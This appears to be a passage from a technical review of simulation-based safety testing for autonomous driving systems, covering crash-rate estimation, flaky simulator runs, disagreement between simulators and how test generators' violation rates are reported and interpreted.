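To avoid waiting for rare errors, the simulator identifies the background vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. Importance sampling then corrects the crash rate by giving less weight to runs that the simulator made more probable. All other vehicles behave naturally, which limits how extreme the weights become. The printed formula for the selected vehicle's behaviour must contain a mistake, since it would give probabilities far above 1. The accompanying text describes a weighted average of natural and dangerous behaviour, which would make sense. Including some natural behaviour also allows the simulator to test manoeuvres that seem harmless but might still lead to a crash.

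In about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan average one crash every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's rate is about 1,000 times higher. The May 2025 version gives the same rate, number of laps and computing time (936 hours), so the October figure is probably the old result rather than a new measurement.

Liu and colleagues give no confidence interval for the rate. An ordinary binomial interval would be wrong because the crashes have different weights, but they could calculate a valid one from the variation between the weighted laps. The main conclusion would probably hold, because even if the estimate were three times too high, Autoware would still crash more than 300 times as often as a human driver. At a rate this high, the extra hard situations were hardly necessary, since 3,500 miles of ordinary simulated traffic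 would produce about ten crashes.

The exact ratio is less reliable. Michigan's average covers all kinds of roads, and human drivers would probably crash more often per mile on a circuit full of junctions and roundabouts. The state's records also leave out many minor bumps that nobody reports to the police, while the simulated crashes include impacts below 5 mph. Both differences make Autoware look worse relative to human drivers.

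The simulator also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them with cameras and lidar. This simplification makes Autoware look better, because the crash rate leaves out crashes caused by failures to detect other road users.

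## When the same test gives different results

The same test case can pass on one run and fail on the next, even if the driving system, the simulator and the settings stay the same. Software engineers call such a test *flaky*. A single run shows only one of its possible results, and repeated runs can give quite different violation rates depending on how testers combine the results.

### Where the variation comes from

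Some variation is deliberate. A simulator may choose the behaviour of background drivers at random, or add noise to camera images to imitate a real camera. The random numbers come from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Fixing the seed removes this source of variation, but it can hide a problem. If a test case fails with 30% of seeds, testers who use only one seed will see it either always pass or always fail.

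Other variation is unintended. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which are designed for speed and smooth images rather than exact repetition. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews the possible causes. One is the time taken to render each image. Some engines advance the physics by however long the previous image took to draw, so the steps are larger on a busy computer and the cars end up in slightly different places. A fixed time step prevents this.

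Another cause is parallel processing, in which tasks run side by side and may finish in a different order each time. The order can change the result because computers round numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Chance and colleagues point out that the same order always gives the same error, so rounding is not itself random.

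The simulator and the driving system are often separate programs, and poor synchronisation can delay a command. In the cut-in, the gap closes at 10 m/s, so if a braking command arrives one 0.05 s step late, the gap is half a metre smaller when braking begins.

The driving system can also behave randomly. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, give as causes randomised algorithms, neural networks whose running time varies, and delays in messages between programs. One system they tested, a lift controller that used a randomised search, could send different lifts to the same passengers on repeat runs even though the simulator was deterministic.

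Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA by running six junction scenarios 1,000 times each. The cars followed scripted paths, so no driving system was involved. The table gives the standard deviation of a road user's position across runs, at the moment when it was largest.

| Scenario | All runs | Computer load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
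| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Collisions involving cars caused the largest differences between runs, because the physics after contact varied each time. This makes counts of any further collisions in the same run unreliable, so Chance and colleagues advise ending a run at the first collision.

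A variation of a few centimetres changes a test's result only if the result is close. Suppose the smallest gap in the cut-in varies with a standard deviation of 7 cm. With a starting gap of 20 m, the car would never crash. At 13.5 m, where it normally has 17 cm to spare, it would crash in about 1% of runs, and at 13.35 m in about 40%. Test generators that search for near-misses are therefore likely to find many flaky cases.

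### How common flaky tests are

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated test cases ten times each in five set-ups. They fixed the random seeds they could control and synchronised the simulator with the driving system. They checked up to four criteria and called a case "hard flaky" on a criterion if it passed in some runs and failed in others. The table shows the criterion with the most flaky cases in each set-up.

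| Driving system and simulator | Test cases | Hard flaky | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot | 1,000 | 16% | Distance from fixed objects |
| Pylot (modular), in CARLA | 1,000 | 6% | Distance from other vehicles |
| Transfuser (end-to-end), in CARLA | 100 | 40% | Staying in lane |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, in traffic | 1,000 | 74% | Distance from other vehicles |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, alone on a one-lane road | 1,000 | 1% | Staying in lane |

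The last two rows use the same simulator and driving system, so the traffic and the more complicated road probably account for most of the difference. The researchers also could not keep the models of the other cars the same between runs in BeamNG, so the repeated runs may not have been identical tests.

Two of the researchers watched all ten runs of each of 40 flaky cases. They saw something physically impossible in only one case, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 cases a vehicle became unstable, for instance by spinning on the spot, and in the other 28 every run looked like normal driving. Discarding strange-looking runs would therefore remove little of the flakiness.

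In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran the end-to-end driving system TransFuser++ ten times on each of 128 scenarios from CARLA's leaderboard. They classed 40 scenarios (31%) as potentially flaky. They also tested a different driving system on 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and found none that were flaky.

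This definition of "flaky" is broader because it covers any change in the number of violations. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky even though it always fails. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA reported zero to five collisions. The researchers suspect a bug in the collision sensor. In another scenario, the outcome did change. The car sometimes crossed a junction safely, sometimes got stuck and sometimes crashed.

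Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found even more flakiness with a newer version of CARLA in a follow-up study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Of 220 short routes, 96 (44%) were flaky, compared with 3 of 1,000 MetaDrive scenarios. The routes differed from those in the first study, so the newer version of CARLA isn't necessarily less repeatable. Collisions with vehicles and driving too slowly varied most, while red-light violations hardly varied.

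In 217 of the 220 CARLA routes, the runs began to differ within the first three simulation steps, which suggests that the problem lies in how CARLA sets up the scene. The study also reports that the similarity between two runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but this makes the runs sound more different than they were. The researchers multiplied the similarities of all the observations and actions up to that point, about 480 numbers, so an average similarity of 99.5% would be enough to bring the result below 10%.

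Ten runs can also miss flakiness. A case that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten, so the true share of flaky cases may be higher than these studies found.

### What flakiness does to a violation rate

Suppose a test case fails in 30% of runs, and testers run it five times. If one failure is enough to fail the case, the chance that they mark it as failed is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

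If they require a majority, at least three of the five runs must fail, and the chance is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{5-k} \approx 16\%.$$

Some testers rerun only the failures and keep those that fail again. The chance is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

These differences also affect the violation rate of a whole test suite. In a hypothetical suite of 100 cases, 10 always fail, 20 fail in 30% of runs and 70 never fail. Testers run each case five times.

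| How testers calculate the rate | Expected violation rate |
|---|---|
| Share of all runs with a violation | 16% |
| Share of cases with at least one failed run | 27% |
| Share of cases in which most runs failed | 13% |
| Share of failed cases after discarding those with mixed results | 12% |

Real test suites show similar effects. Amini and colleagues compared 1,000 cases run once with 1,000 cases run ten times, counting a case as failed if any of its runs failed. With ten runs, the number of cases in which Pylot failed to keep its distance from other vehicles rose from 19 to 66. The number in which BeamNG's driver failed to keep its lane in traffic rose from 240 to 669.

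The right rule depends on the purpose. The share of runs with a violation is the best estimate of how often violations occur. Counting any failure is better for finding faults, since a car that hits a pedestrian in 30% of runs has a serious problem that a majority vote would usually hide. Discarding flaky cases has the same drawback, but it matters less when there are few of them. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes a data set from which the researchers removed the 1–5% of cases that were flaky.

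Even the share of runs that fail can mislead. If a test case fails in 30% of runs, but only when the computer is busy, that rate depends on the computer and is little evidence of risk on the road.

Flaky failures are also hard to debug, because a developer who reruns the test may see it pass. Valle and colleagues cut failing tests down to the parts needed to trigger the failure. The shorter tests often reproduced the failure more reliably, though the experiments involved lifts and a mobile robot, not cars.

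### Repeating cases or adding new ones

Repeating a case gives a better estimate of how often that case fails, but reveals nothing about situations outside the test suite. If testers choose $m$ cases at random from a large scenario class and run each one $r$ times, the variance of the estimated violation rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m\,r}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation *between* cases, due to some being harder than others, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variation *within* a case, from one run to the next. Adding repeats shrinks only the second term, while adding cases shrinks both.

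If the cases in the whole scenario class are like those in the invented suite, the variance is 0.092 between cases and 0.042 within cases. The standard error of an estimated violation rate is the square root of that estimate's variance.

| Test plan | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, once each | 100 | 3.7 |
| 100 cases, five times each | 500 | 3.2 |
| 100 cases, repeated without limit | Unlimited | 3.0 |
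| 500 cases, once each | 500 | 1.6 |

Running 100 cases five times each is only about as informative as running 133 different cases once each, so running 500 different cases once each would be far more informative.

Repeats are more valuable if testers care only about a fixed set of cases, such as a benchmark they run after every software update. Variation between cases then adds no uncertainty, so running each case five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 2.0 to 0.9 percentage points. Without repeats, developers could blame the update for a failure that happened by chance.

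A sensible compromise is to measure flakiness on a small sample first. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Another option is to repeat only suspicious cases. Amini and colleagues trained a program to predict from the first run whether a case was flaky. For Pylot, this reduced the number of simulations from 10,000 to 3,631. The runs the search found were more dangerous than those found when each case was run once, but less dangerous than those found when every case was run ten times.

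### When simulators disagree

A test that gives the same result every time in one simulator may give a different result in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system on a 70 m road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

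The researchers built a test generator called MultiSim to find failures that do not depend on one simulator. It runs each new road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car fails in both. An older method, digital siblings, searches separately in each simulator and then combines the results. The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems and called a failure "valid" if it occurred in all three simulators.

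| Method | Average share of failures that were valid |
|---|---|
| Search in one simulator | 47% |
| Digital siblings | 65% |
| MultiSim | 70% |

More than half of the failures from one simulator did not recur in all three. Those that did recur may not all be real faults in the driving system, although Sorokin and colleagues assume they are, because the three simulators could share an unrealistic model of, for example, tyres or steering. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be a real fault if only that simulator models its cause.

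Flakiness also complicates comparisons between simulators. If a case fails 30% of the time in each of three simulators, a single run in each will produce three failures only 2.7% of the time. When only some of the runs fail, the failure would seem to depend on the simulator, even though its probability is the same in all three. Testers need repeated runs in each simulator to tell whether the failure rates actually differ.

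### Simple and detailed simulators

Simulators also differ in how much detail they include. A simple one may give the driving system the exact positions of other road users and use a basic model of the car's motion. A detailed one generates camera or lidar data and models the physics more fully, but takes longer to run.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared simple and detailed simulators on 592 scenarios. They tested Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, and the planner FrenetiX. The two kinds of simulator gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

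Most of this agreement came from scenarios that passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both, which is at most about 7% of those that failed in at least one. The simple simulators missed failures more often than they produced failures that did not occur in the detailed simulators.

Some of the disagreement may be due to flakiness, because the researchers ran each scenario only once in each simulator. If a scenario fails 30% of the time, two runs of it in the same simulator will give different results 42% of the time.

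SimFusion is designed to combine the speed of the simple simulator with the realism of the detailed one. It is trained on the paired runs to predict how likely the two are to agree. During a search for failures, it uses the simple simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80% and the detailed one otherwise. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. All methods in the same row had the same amount of time. The "prediction model" method estimates the results of some detailed runs instead of running them.

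| Test | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Prediction model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to SimFusion learning which simulator to use, but that may explain less than half of it. In the lane-change test, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random, so the random version must have found about 36, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

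The cut-in results show that a violation rate can depend heavily on the simulator. About 40% of the cases in the detailed search were failures, while the simple search found no confirmed failures in more than 3,600 cases.

SimFusion's own results are also a poor basis for a violation rate, because some of its passes are wrong. When the researchers used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of cases that had passed in the simple one, 20% of the emergency-braking cases and 16% of the lane-change cases failed.

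Testers can correct a simple simulator's violation rate by rerunning some of its cases in a more detailed one. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen cases produce 100 failures and 900 passes in the simple simulator. Testers rerun all 100 failures in the detailed simulator, and 60 fail again. They also rerun 100 randomly chosen passes, of which 20 fail, so about 180 of the 900 passes are probably missed failures. The corrected violation rate is (60 + 180) / 1,000 = 24%, compared with 10% from the simple simulator. This takes 200 detailed runs instead of 1,000, but the estimate is less precise, with a range of roughly 17–32%.

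### Showing that a simulator is credible

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the detailed simulator, which may also be wrong. Chance and colleagues distinguish *precision*, where repeated runs give nearly the same result, from *accuracy*, where the results match a reference such as the real world. A simulator can be perfectly precise but get the braking distance wrong every time. Repeatability alone therefore does not show that a simulator has the credibility the new UN rules require.

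To check precision, testers first decide how much variation they can accept. Chance and colleagues chose a tolerance of 1 cm, because with a tolerance of 1 m they could not tell a collision from a near miss. They checked the computer's memory for faults, fixed the time step, and repeated each scenario at different levels of computer load.

Detecting rare differences between runs also took many repeats. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but three differed by more than about 10 cm. A trial of 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of missing this problem.

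Checking accuracy requires measurements from real vehicles. If the real car in the cut-in braked at only 4.5 m/s² on a wet road, instead of the simulated 6 m/s², it would need a starting gap of more than 16.1 m to avoid a crash, instead of 13.3 m. Over the 51 starting gaps from 10 m to 60 m, it would have 7 collisions, compared with 4 in simulation.

Testers can measure braking separately, but they also need to compare complete simulated runs with runs on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did. Their results for the same test case varied widely from run to run, so a single match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, and a single mismatch does not prove it wrong. Testers should compare the range of results and the share of failures over several runs, both on the track and in the simulator.

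The evidence applies only to the conditions that testers have checked. Agreement between simulated and real braking in dry weather does not show that simulated cameras behave realistically in heavy rain. A new version of the simulator, or even a different computer, can change the results, so testers need to repeat at least some checks after each change.

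## Violation rate as a measure of a test generator's reach

Researchers who study test generators treat a high violation rate as a success. They often also say that a generator *generalises* if it causes many violations in several towns, on several types of road or with several driving systems. The strength of that claim depends partly on how the generator found its test cases.

Most generators repeatedly create a test case, run it, score the result and use the score to change the next case. In the cut-in, a generator might first try starting gaps from 10 m to 60 m, then concentrate on those that ended closest to a collision. Over the whole range, the driving system in the earlier example crashed in 4 of 51 runs, or 8%. If the search has narrowed to gaps of 10–15 m, the rate is 4 of 6, or 67%, although the car drives the same way. A longer search also tends to have a higher violation rate,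 because more of its runs come after the generator has found the dangerous region.

### How PToP searches

PToP, the generator Liang and colleagues present in *From Particles to Perils*, searches a much larger space. One CARLA town has 372 possible starting points, so the ego vehicle and just five others can start in about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ arrangements. PToP places 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all initially at rest, and gives the ego vehicle a route of up to 200 m. Each round has four steps.

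1. *Propose.* PToP draws random starting arrangements and picks the one least like those it has already run.
2. *Refine.* A small neural network, the hazard model, predicts how dangerous each object will become from where it starts relative to the ego vehicle. PToP moves the five highest-scoring objects to more dangerous starting positions.
3. *Run.* A second program steers the objects during the simulation to provoke a violation.
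4. *Learn.* PToP scores how close each object came to harm, from its distance, heading and closing speed around the closest moment, and retrains the hazard model on these scores.

In the first step, if $T$ is the set of arrangements already run and $C$ the set of candidates, the choice is

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; \min_{t \in T}\; \operatorname{dist}(c, t).$$

The second step uses *Stein variational gradient descent* (SVGD), a method that moves a group of points towards promising regions without letting them bunch together. Each object $i$ has a starting position and heading $x_i$, which PToP shifts in the direction

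$$\phi(x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl[k(x_j, x_i)\,\tau\,\nabla h(x_j) + \beta\,\nabla_{x_j} k(x_j, x_i)\Bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the number of objects (five), $h$ is the predicted hazard, and $k$ increases as two objects get closer. The first term pulls the objects towards greater danger, and the second pushes them apart. The constants $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each effect.

The push acts between objects in the same test case, so it stops them from all starting in the same spot. Variety between test cases seems to come from the first step. When Liang and colleagues replaced that step with purely random proposals, the average distance between violating cases fell to about the level of random starts.

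### PToP's violation rates

Liang and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and CARLA's built-in autopilot, the Traffic Manager, in four CARLA towns. For the third step they tried two programs: KING, which makes small continuous adjustments to each object's motion, and a program trained by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning (RL). They ran each combination 400 times and repeated this four times, so each rate below comes from 1,600 runs. Each cell gives the rate for KING first, then RL.

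| Town | Apollo | Autoware | Traffic Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 (small town) | 23.1% / 20.9% | 28.7% / 31.1% | 28.6% / 33.7% |
| Town 4 (motorway) | 18.3% / 18.8% | 22.2% / 24.5% | 21.5% / 23.4% |
| Town 7 (rural) | 30.1% / 28.0% | 37.2% / 35.3% | 37.9% / 34.8% |
| Town 10 (city) | 19.8% / 21.3% | 27.6% / 31.0% | 29.5% / 33.5% |

The PToP paper concludes that PToP works well with both steering programs and finds violations in every town and with every driving system tested, so its effects do not depend on one road layout or one software design. The table supports the claim that it finds violations. To show that PToP finds more violations than other generators, the paper compares it with three of them, but only on Apollo.

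| Generator | Starting arrangement | Town 1 | Town 4 | Town 7 | Town 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PToP (with KING) | PToP's first two steps | 23.1% | 18.3% | 30.1% | 19.8% |
| KING | Random | 21.0% | 15.2% | 26.1% | 17.1% |
| MOSAT | Bred from earlier cases | 19.4% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% |
| GARL | Bred from earlier cases | 18.1% | 15.0% | 24.6% | 17.9% |

The improvement of "up to 27.68%" in the paper's summary is the relative increase over GARL in Town 1, from 18.06% to 23.06%, or 5 percentage points. GARL was originally a method for testing drone landings. KING is a more informative comparison because it steers the objects in the same way as PToP and differs only in how they start. PToP's lead over KING is 2 to 4 percentage points.

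Even PToP's lead over KING is uncertain, because the significance tests compare only four repeats per town. The difference is significant at the 5% level in Towns 4 and 10 but not in Towns 1 and 7. Some of the printed statistics also conflict. In Town 10, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, which does not fit the p-value of 0.035. In Town 1, most of the interval lies below zero, although PToP's average is higher. Liang and colleagues also run a Wilcoxon test and attribute its weaker results to the small sample. With four pairs, its p-value cannot fall below 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so it could not have found any of the differences significant at the 5% level.

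It is also unclear which part of PToP produces the gain. Averaged over the four towns, the violation rate is 22.8% for the full method, 19.9% for random starts, and 19.7% for a version that proposes arrangements at random but keeps the SVGD step, which moves objects towards danger. The SVGD step alone therefore brought no visible benefit. Liang and colleagues did not test well-spread proposals without SVGD, so spreading the proposals might account for the whole improvement.

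In the comparison with the rule-based generator TARGET, PToP found 91.31 violations in six hours and TARGET found 40.5. These counts are meant to cover both Apollo and Autoware and to exclude red-light violations. But 91.31 is exactly the average number per 400 runs that PToP's four Apollo rates give when red-light violations are included, so PToP's count may include them too.

All four generators have their highest violation rate in Town 7 and their lowest in Town 4. For PToP, the gap between those towns is 12 points, about twice its largest lead over any other generator. Much of the variation therefore comes from the town, including which clauses of the four-part definition can apply there. Random starts with KING also cause violations in every town, so they generalise too if that is enough to count as generalising.

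### MARL-OT on different types of road

*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) compares road types instead of towns. Its generator controls three background vehicles, trained by reinforcement learning for about 15 minutes to surround the ego vehicle as a team. Once a vehicle is in position, rules based on patterns from real crashes take over and make it brake, cut in or overtake.

The tests ran in the MetaDrive simulator, with 200 runs per combination and five repeats. The table shows violation rates on four-lane roads for a driving system based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a safe distance. "Separate RL" means that each background vehicle learned by reinforcement learning without cooperating with the others, and "genetic search" breeds new cases from earlier ones.

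| Road type | MARL-OT | Separate RL | Genetic search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Roundabout | 10.3% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Merge | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| T-junction | 11.1% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Circular road | 14.9% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Crossroads | 9.3% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Mixed route | 13.0% | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

MARL-OT has the highest violation rate on every road type, but its advantage over separate RL varies widely. The paper's main figure, an improvement of up to 136.2%, comes from the T-junction. The improvement is less than 1% on merges, and the difference at crossroads could easily be chance. Traffic is crowded where lanes merge, so even random driving causes a fair number of violations there and coordination adds little.

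The violation rate depends on road width as well as road type. At roundabouts, MARL-OT's rate with the IDM system falls from 35.0% on two lanes to 10.3% on four. Liang and Zheng also tested a driving system trained by reinforcement learning. MARL-OT's rate was higher with this system than with IDM in all 21 combinations of road type and width, reaching 45.7% at two-lane T-junctions.

The definition of a violation may favour MARL-OT, which was built to cause trouble using several vehicles at once. Crashes and "extremely abnormal" driving count as violations only if at least two nearby background vehicles contributed.

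### Rerunning the search or reusing the test cases

Saying that a test generator "generalises" can mean that its search also succeeds on a new driving system, that its existing test cases also make that system fail, or that it finds different kinds of fault. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

Suppose a search on the cut-in finds that the usual driving system, which brakes at 6 m/s², crashes at a starting gap of 13 m. A second system reacts equally fast but brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs a gap of only 11.25 m and would not crash in the old 13 m test. A new search would find that it crashes at 11 m, so the method would have worked again. Both systems crash because they react too slowly for such a small gap.

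PToP and MARL-OT search for new cases with each driving system, so they provide evidence only that the search works again. In CARS, Xiao and colleagues trained their adversarial background vehicles once, then replaced the planner under test without retraining the vehicles. For one of the new planners, the three reference drivers would still have avoided about 80–97% of the collisions, nearly the same share as with the original planner. But the background vehicles could still react to the new planner, so the test cases were not fixed here either.

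Reusing identical cases matters for benchmarks and official approval, where every driving system should face the same test. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) built an early and influential benchmark of this kind, *SafeBench*. They used four generators to create 3,140 test cases in CARLA, based on eight common types of crash. They then ran every case with four driving systems trained by different forms of reinforcement learning, and kept the 2,352 cases in which at least two systems crashed.

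The paper reports that 85.5% of the cases from Carla Scenario Generator, its best generator for transfer, cause collisions with other, unseen driving systems. That figure is the generator's selection rate, the share of its cases in which at least two of the four systems crashed, so a case counts as a full success even if two systems handled it safely. The four systems were also less independent than "unseen" suggests, because some of the generators had searched for dangerous cases with a system trained by the same method as one of the four, from a different random seed.

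Selection also raises the collision rates that the benchmark reports afterwards. Every remaining case made at least two of the four systems crash, so their average collision rate on those cases should be at least 50% if the results are repeatable, even if crashes don't transfer between systems. For example, if four systems each crashed in 30% of cases, independently of one another, and testers kept only the cases in which at least two crashed, the four systems' average rate on those cases would be 57%, while a fifth such system would still crash in only 30% of them.

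Systems that had no part in the selection give a fairer estimate. Xu and colleagues tested seven more, which crashed in 42–83% of the selected cases. Their average was 67%, compared with 75% for the four systems used in the selection, so many of the cases did cause crashes in other systems. But the seven were very similar to the four, having been trained in the same town with the same rewards, and without their crash rates on the rejected cases we can't tell how much the selection helped.

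The four selecting systems also had limited input: only the distance to the next waypoint, their forward speed, their turning speed and a signal for a vehicle ahead. Some cases may have "transferred" because none of the four could detect a cyclist coming from the side. The system with the lowest collision rate, 42%, also received an overhead image of its surroundings.

Test cases can transfer very unevenly between driving systems. In *ChatScene*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) used a language model to write descriptions of dangerous situations and turn them into CARLA test cases. For each generator, they selected the most dangerous cases using a driving system trained with SAC, a form of reinforcement learning. They then ran these cases on systems trained with SAC and two other forms, PPO and TD3.

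| Generator | Collisions with SAC | Collisions with PPO | Collisions with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | 64% | 36% | 75% |
| AdvSim | 60% | 68% | 48% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 73% | 58% | 73% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 81% | 31% | 76% |
| ChatScene | 83% | 81% | 86% |

On the SAC system, Adversarial Trajectory Optimization looks almost as effective as ChatScene. On the PPO system, its violation rate falls to 31%, and in one type of junction test it falls from 90% to 5%. ChatScene's cases transfer much better, but Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 most dangerous of the 2,500 cases they simulated for each type of situation, so the 81–86% violation rate applies to just 4% of those cases.

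Newer tests use a wider range of driving systems. *ScenePilot* (2026) runs its selected cases on the same three kinds of learned system and on four others, including CARLA's autopilot and the end-to-end system TransFuser. A system's design can greatly affect how often it collides. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025), a planner based on IDM often had lower collision rates because it treated the attacking car as a vehicle to follow and braked early.

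### Whether the faults are of different kinds

A generator could cause thousands of violations on every map and still reveal only one fault. Liang and colleagues suspect that Autoware sometimes fails to detect stationary or slow vehicles in CARLA and drives into them, a problem an earlier study had reported. If so, PToP could trigger the same failure on many different streets.

PToP's measures of diversity would not reveal this repetition, because they describe the tests rather than the causes of the violations. One, *parameter distance*, is the average difference between the starting arrangements of violating cases. Two crashes into stopped cars on different streets are far apart on this measure even if they have the same cause. Another, *map coverage*, is the share of the town's starting points used by nearby objects in violating cases. It tends to rise with the number of violations, so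 it partly measures the same thing as the violation rate.

The result also depends on the measure. In all four towns, PToP beats random starts with KING on parameter distance and map coverage but is slightly behind on the share of the road network that the objects drove over. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises existing methods for relying on isolated measures of diversity that do not account for how factors interact.

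Sorting violations by what went wrong is more useful. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) used one generator to test three driving systems and counted front, side and rear collisions separately. The systems had different weaknesses. One learned system did well at low speed but failed when other cars behaved aggressively at high speed. Even these categories are coarse, since a front collision can result from late detection, a wrong prediction or weak braking. To count faults, developers have to trace each violation to its cause, or fix the suspected fault and check which violations disappear.

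### Other explanations for a high rate

Impossible tests can raise the violation rate without revealing any fault. In one MARL-OT crash, a car repeatedly moved into the ego vehicle's lane while two others blocked the escape route. Liang and Zheng write that in such cases the ego vehicle cannot avoid a violation even if it responds promptly, but they still treat them as possible bugs. A better score for the generator is the number of collisions that a reference driver would have avoided.

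Some generators filter out unavoidable crashes in advance. Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) found in *ReGentS* that KING often made a car hit the ego vehicle from behind. Their version excludes background vehicles that spend most of the original recording in a 45-degree zone behind the ego vehicle. This removes many unavoidable crashes but, like other at-fault rules, can also exclude crashes that the ego vehicle causes by braking needlessly.

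Viewers' ratings of realism do not show whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a crash. Liang and colleagues asked 30 drivers to rate how realistic the paths of surrounding vehicles looked in 12 videos. The median rating was neutral or better for every video, although one viewer complained that the cars were "constantly changing lanes". *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) instead measures realism directly, by penalising implausible movements and comparing speeds, turning rates and accelerations with recorded traffic. These measures help to identify artificial behaviour, but they do not show whether the crash was avoidable either.

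For *duplicates*, testers can count distinct violations, and for a *broad definition*, they can count each type of event separately.

Almost any generator can look effective when the driving system it tests is weak. Yin and colleagues' driving system crashed in 25.5% of 200 recordings of real traffic before any generator had modified them, and in 69.5% after ReGentS had. They therefore also report success rates for only the recordings that were originally free of collisions. On these, ReGentS caused a crash in 60% and KING in 49%. KING's success rate had been about 80% in its original tests, which used artificial traffic, so its performance did not fully carry over to real recordings.

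The remedy is to run the same driving system in ordinary traffic and in randomly generated cases, with the same definition of a violation and the same number of runs. PToP's comparison with random starts does only part of this, because KING still steers the objects towards the ego vehicle. Without a run in ordinary traffic, it is unclear how often Apollo would have crossed a line or got stuck anyway.

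Random testing can also be hard to beat. In MARL-OT's experiments, genetic search did worse than random driving on three of the seven road types. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier study in which a generator trained by reinforcement learning had outperformed random testing, but did not find the same advantage. A redesigned version did beat random testing, so the idea was sound, but the original result was not reliable evidence for it.

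### Why the rate does not estimate risk on the road

Even a rate free of all these problems would not show how often a car will crash in real traffic, because the generator is designed to find dangerous situations. PToP's rate for Apollo in Town 1 is 23%, on routes of up to 200 m. If ordinary driving had the same rate, there would be at least one violation every 870 m on average.

Testers can also choose how dangerous the cases are. The generator in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) has an adjustable risk level, so the same driving system can have a low or a high violation rate depending on the setting. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports one practitioner's warning that critical cases generated by optimisation or AI can be unrepresentative of real driving.

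Importance sampling cannot readily correct PToP's violation rate, and the same is true of many generators that search for violations. Testers can still start from the violations PToP finds. For a crash, they can describe the situation that led to it, estimate how often vehicles encounter that situation, and run a representative sample of such situations to find out how much it adds to the risk on the road.

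## Violation rate as a measure of how well a driving system generalises

A good test generator causes violations wherever it is used, while a good driving system avoids them even in situations that are new to it. A low violation rate is evidence that a system generalises this well only if the test cases were new to it. If the same situations appeared in the training data, the system may have memorised what to do in them.

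### The generalisation gap

The *generalisation gap* is the violation rate on unfamiliar cases minus the rate on comparable familiar ones:

$$G = R_{\text{unfamiliar}} - R_{\text{familiar}}.$$

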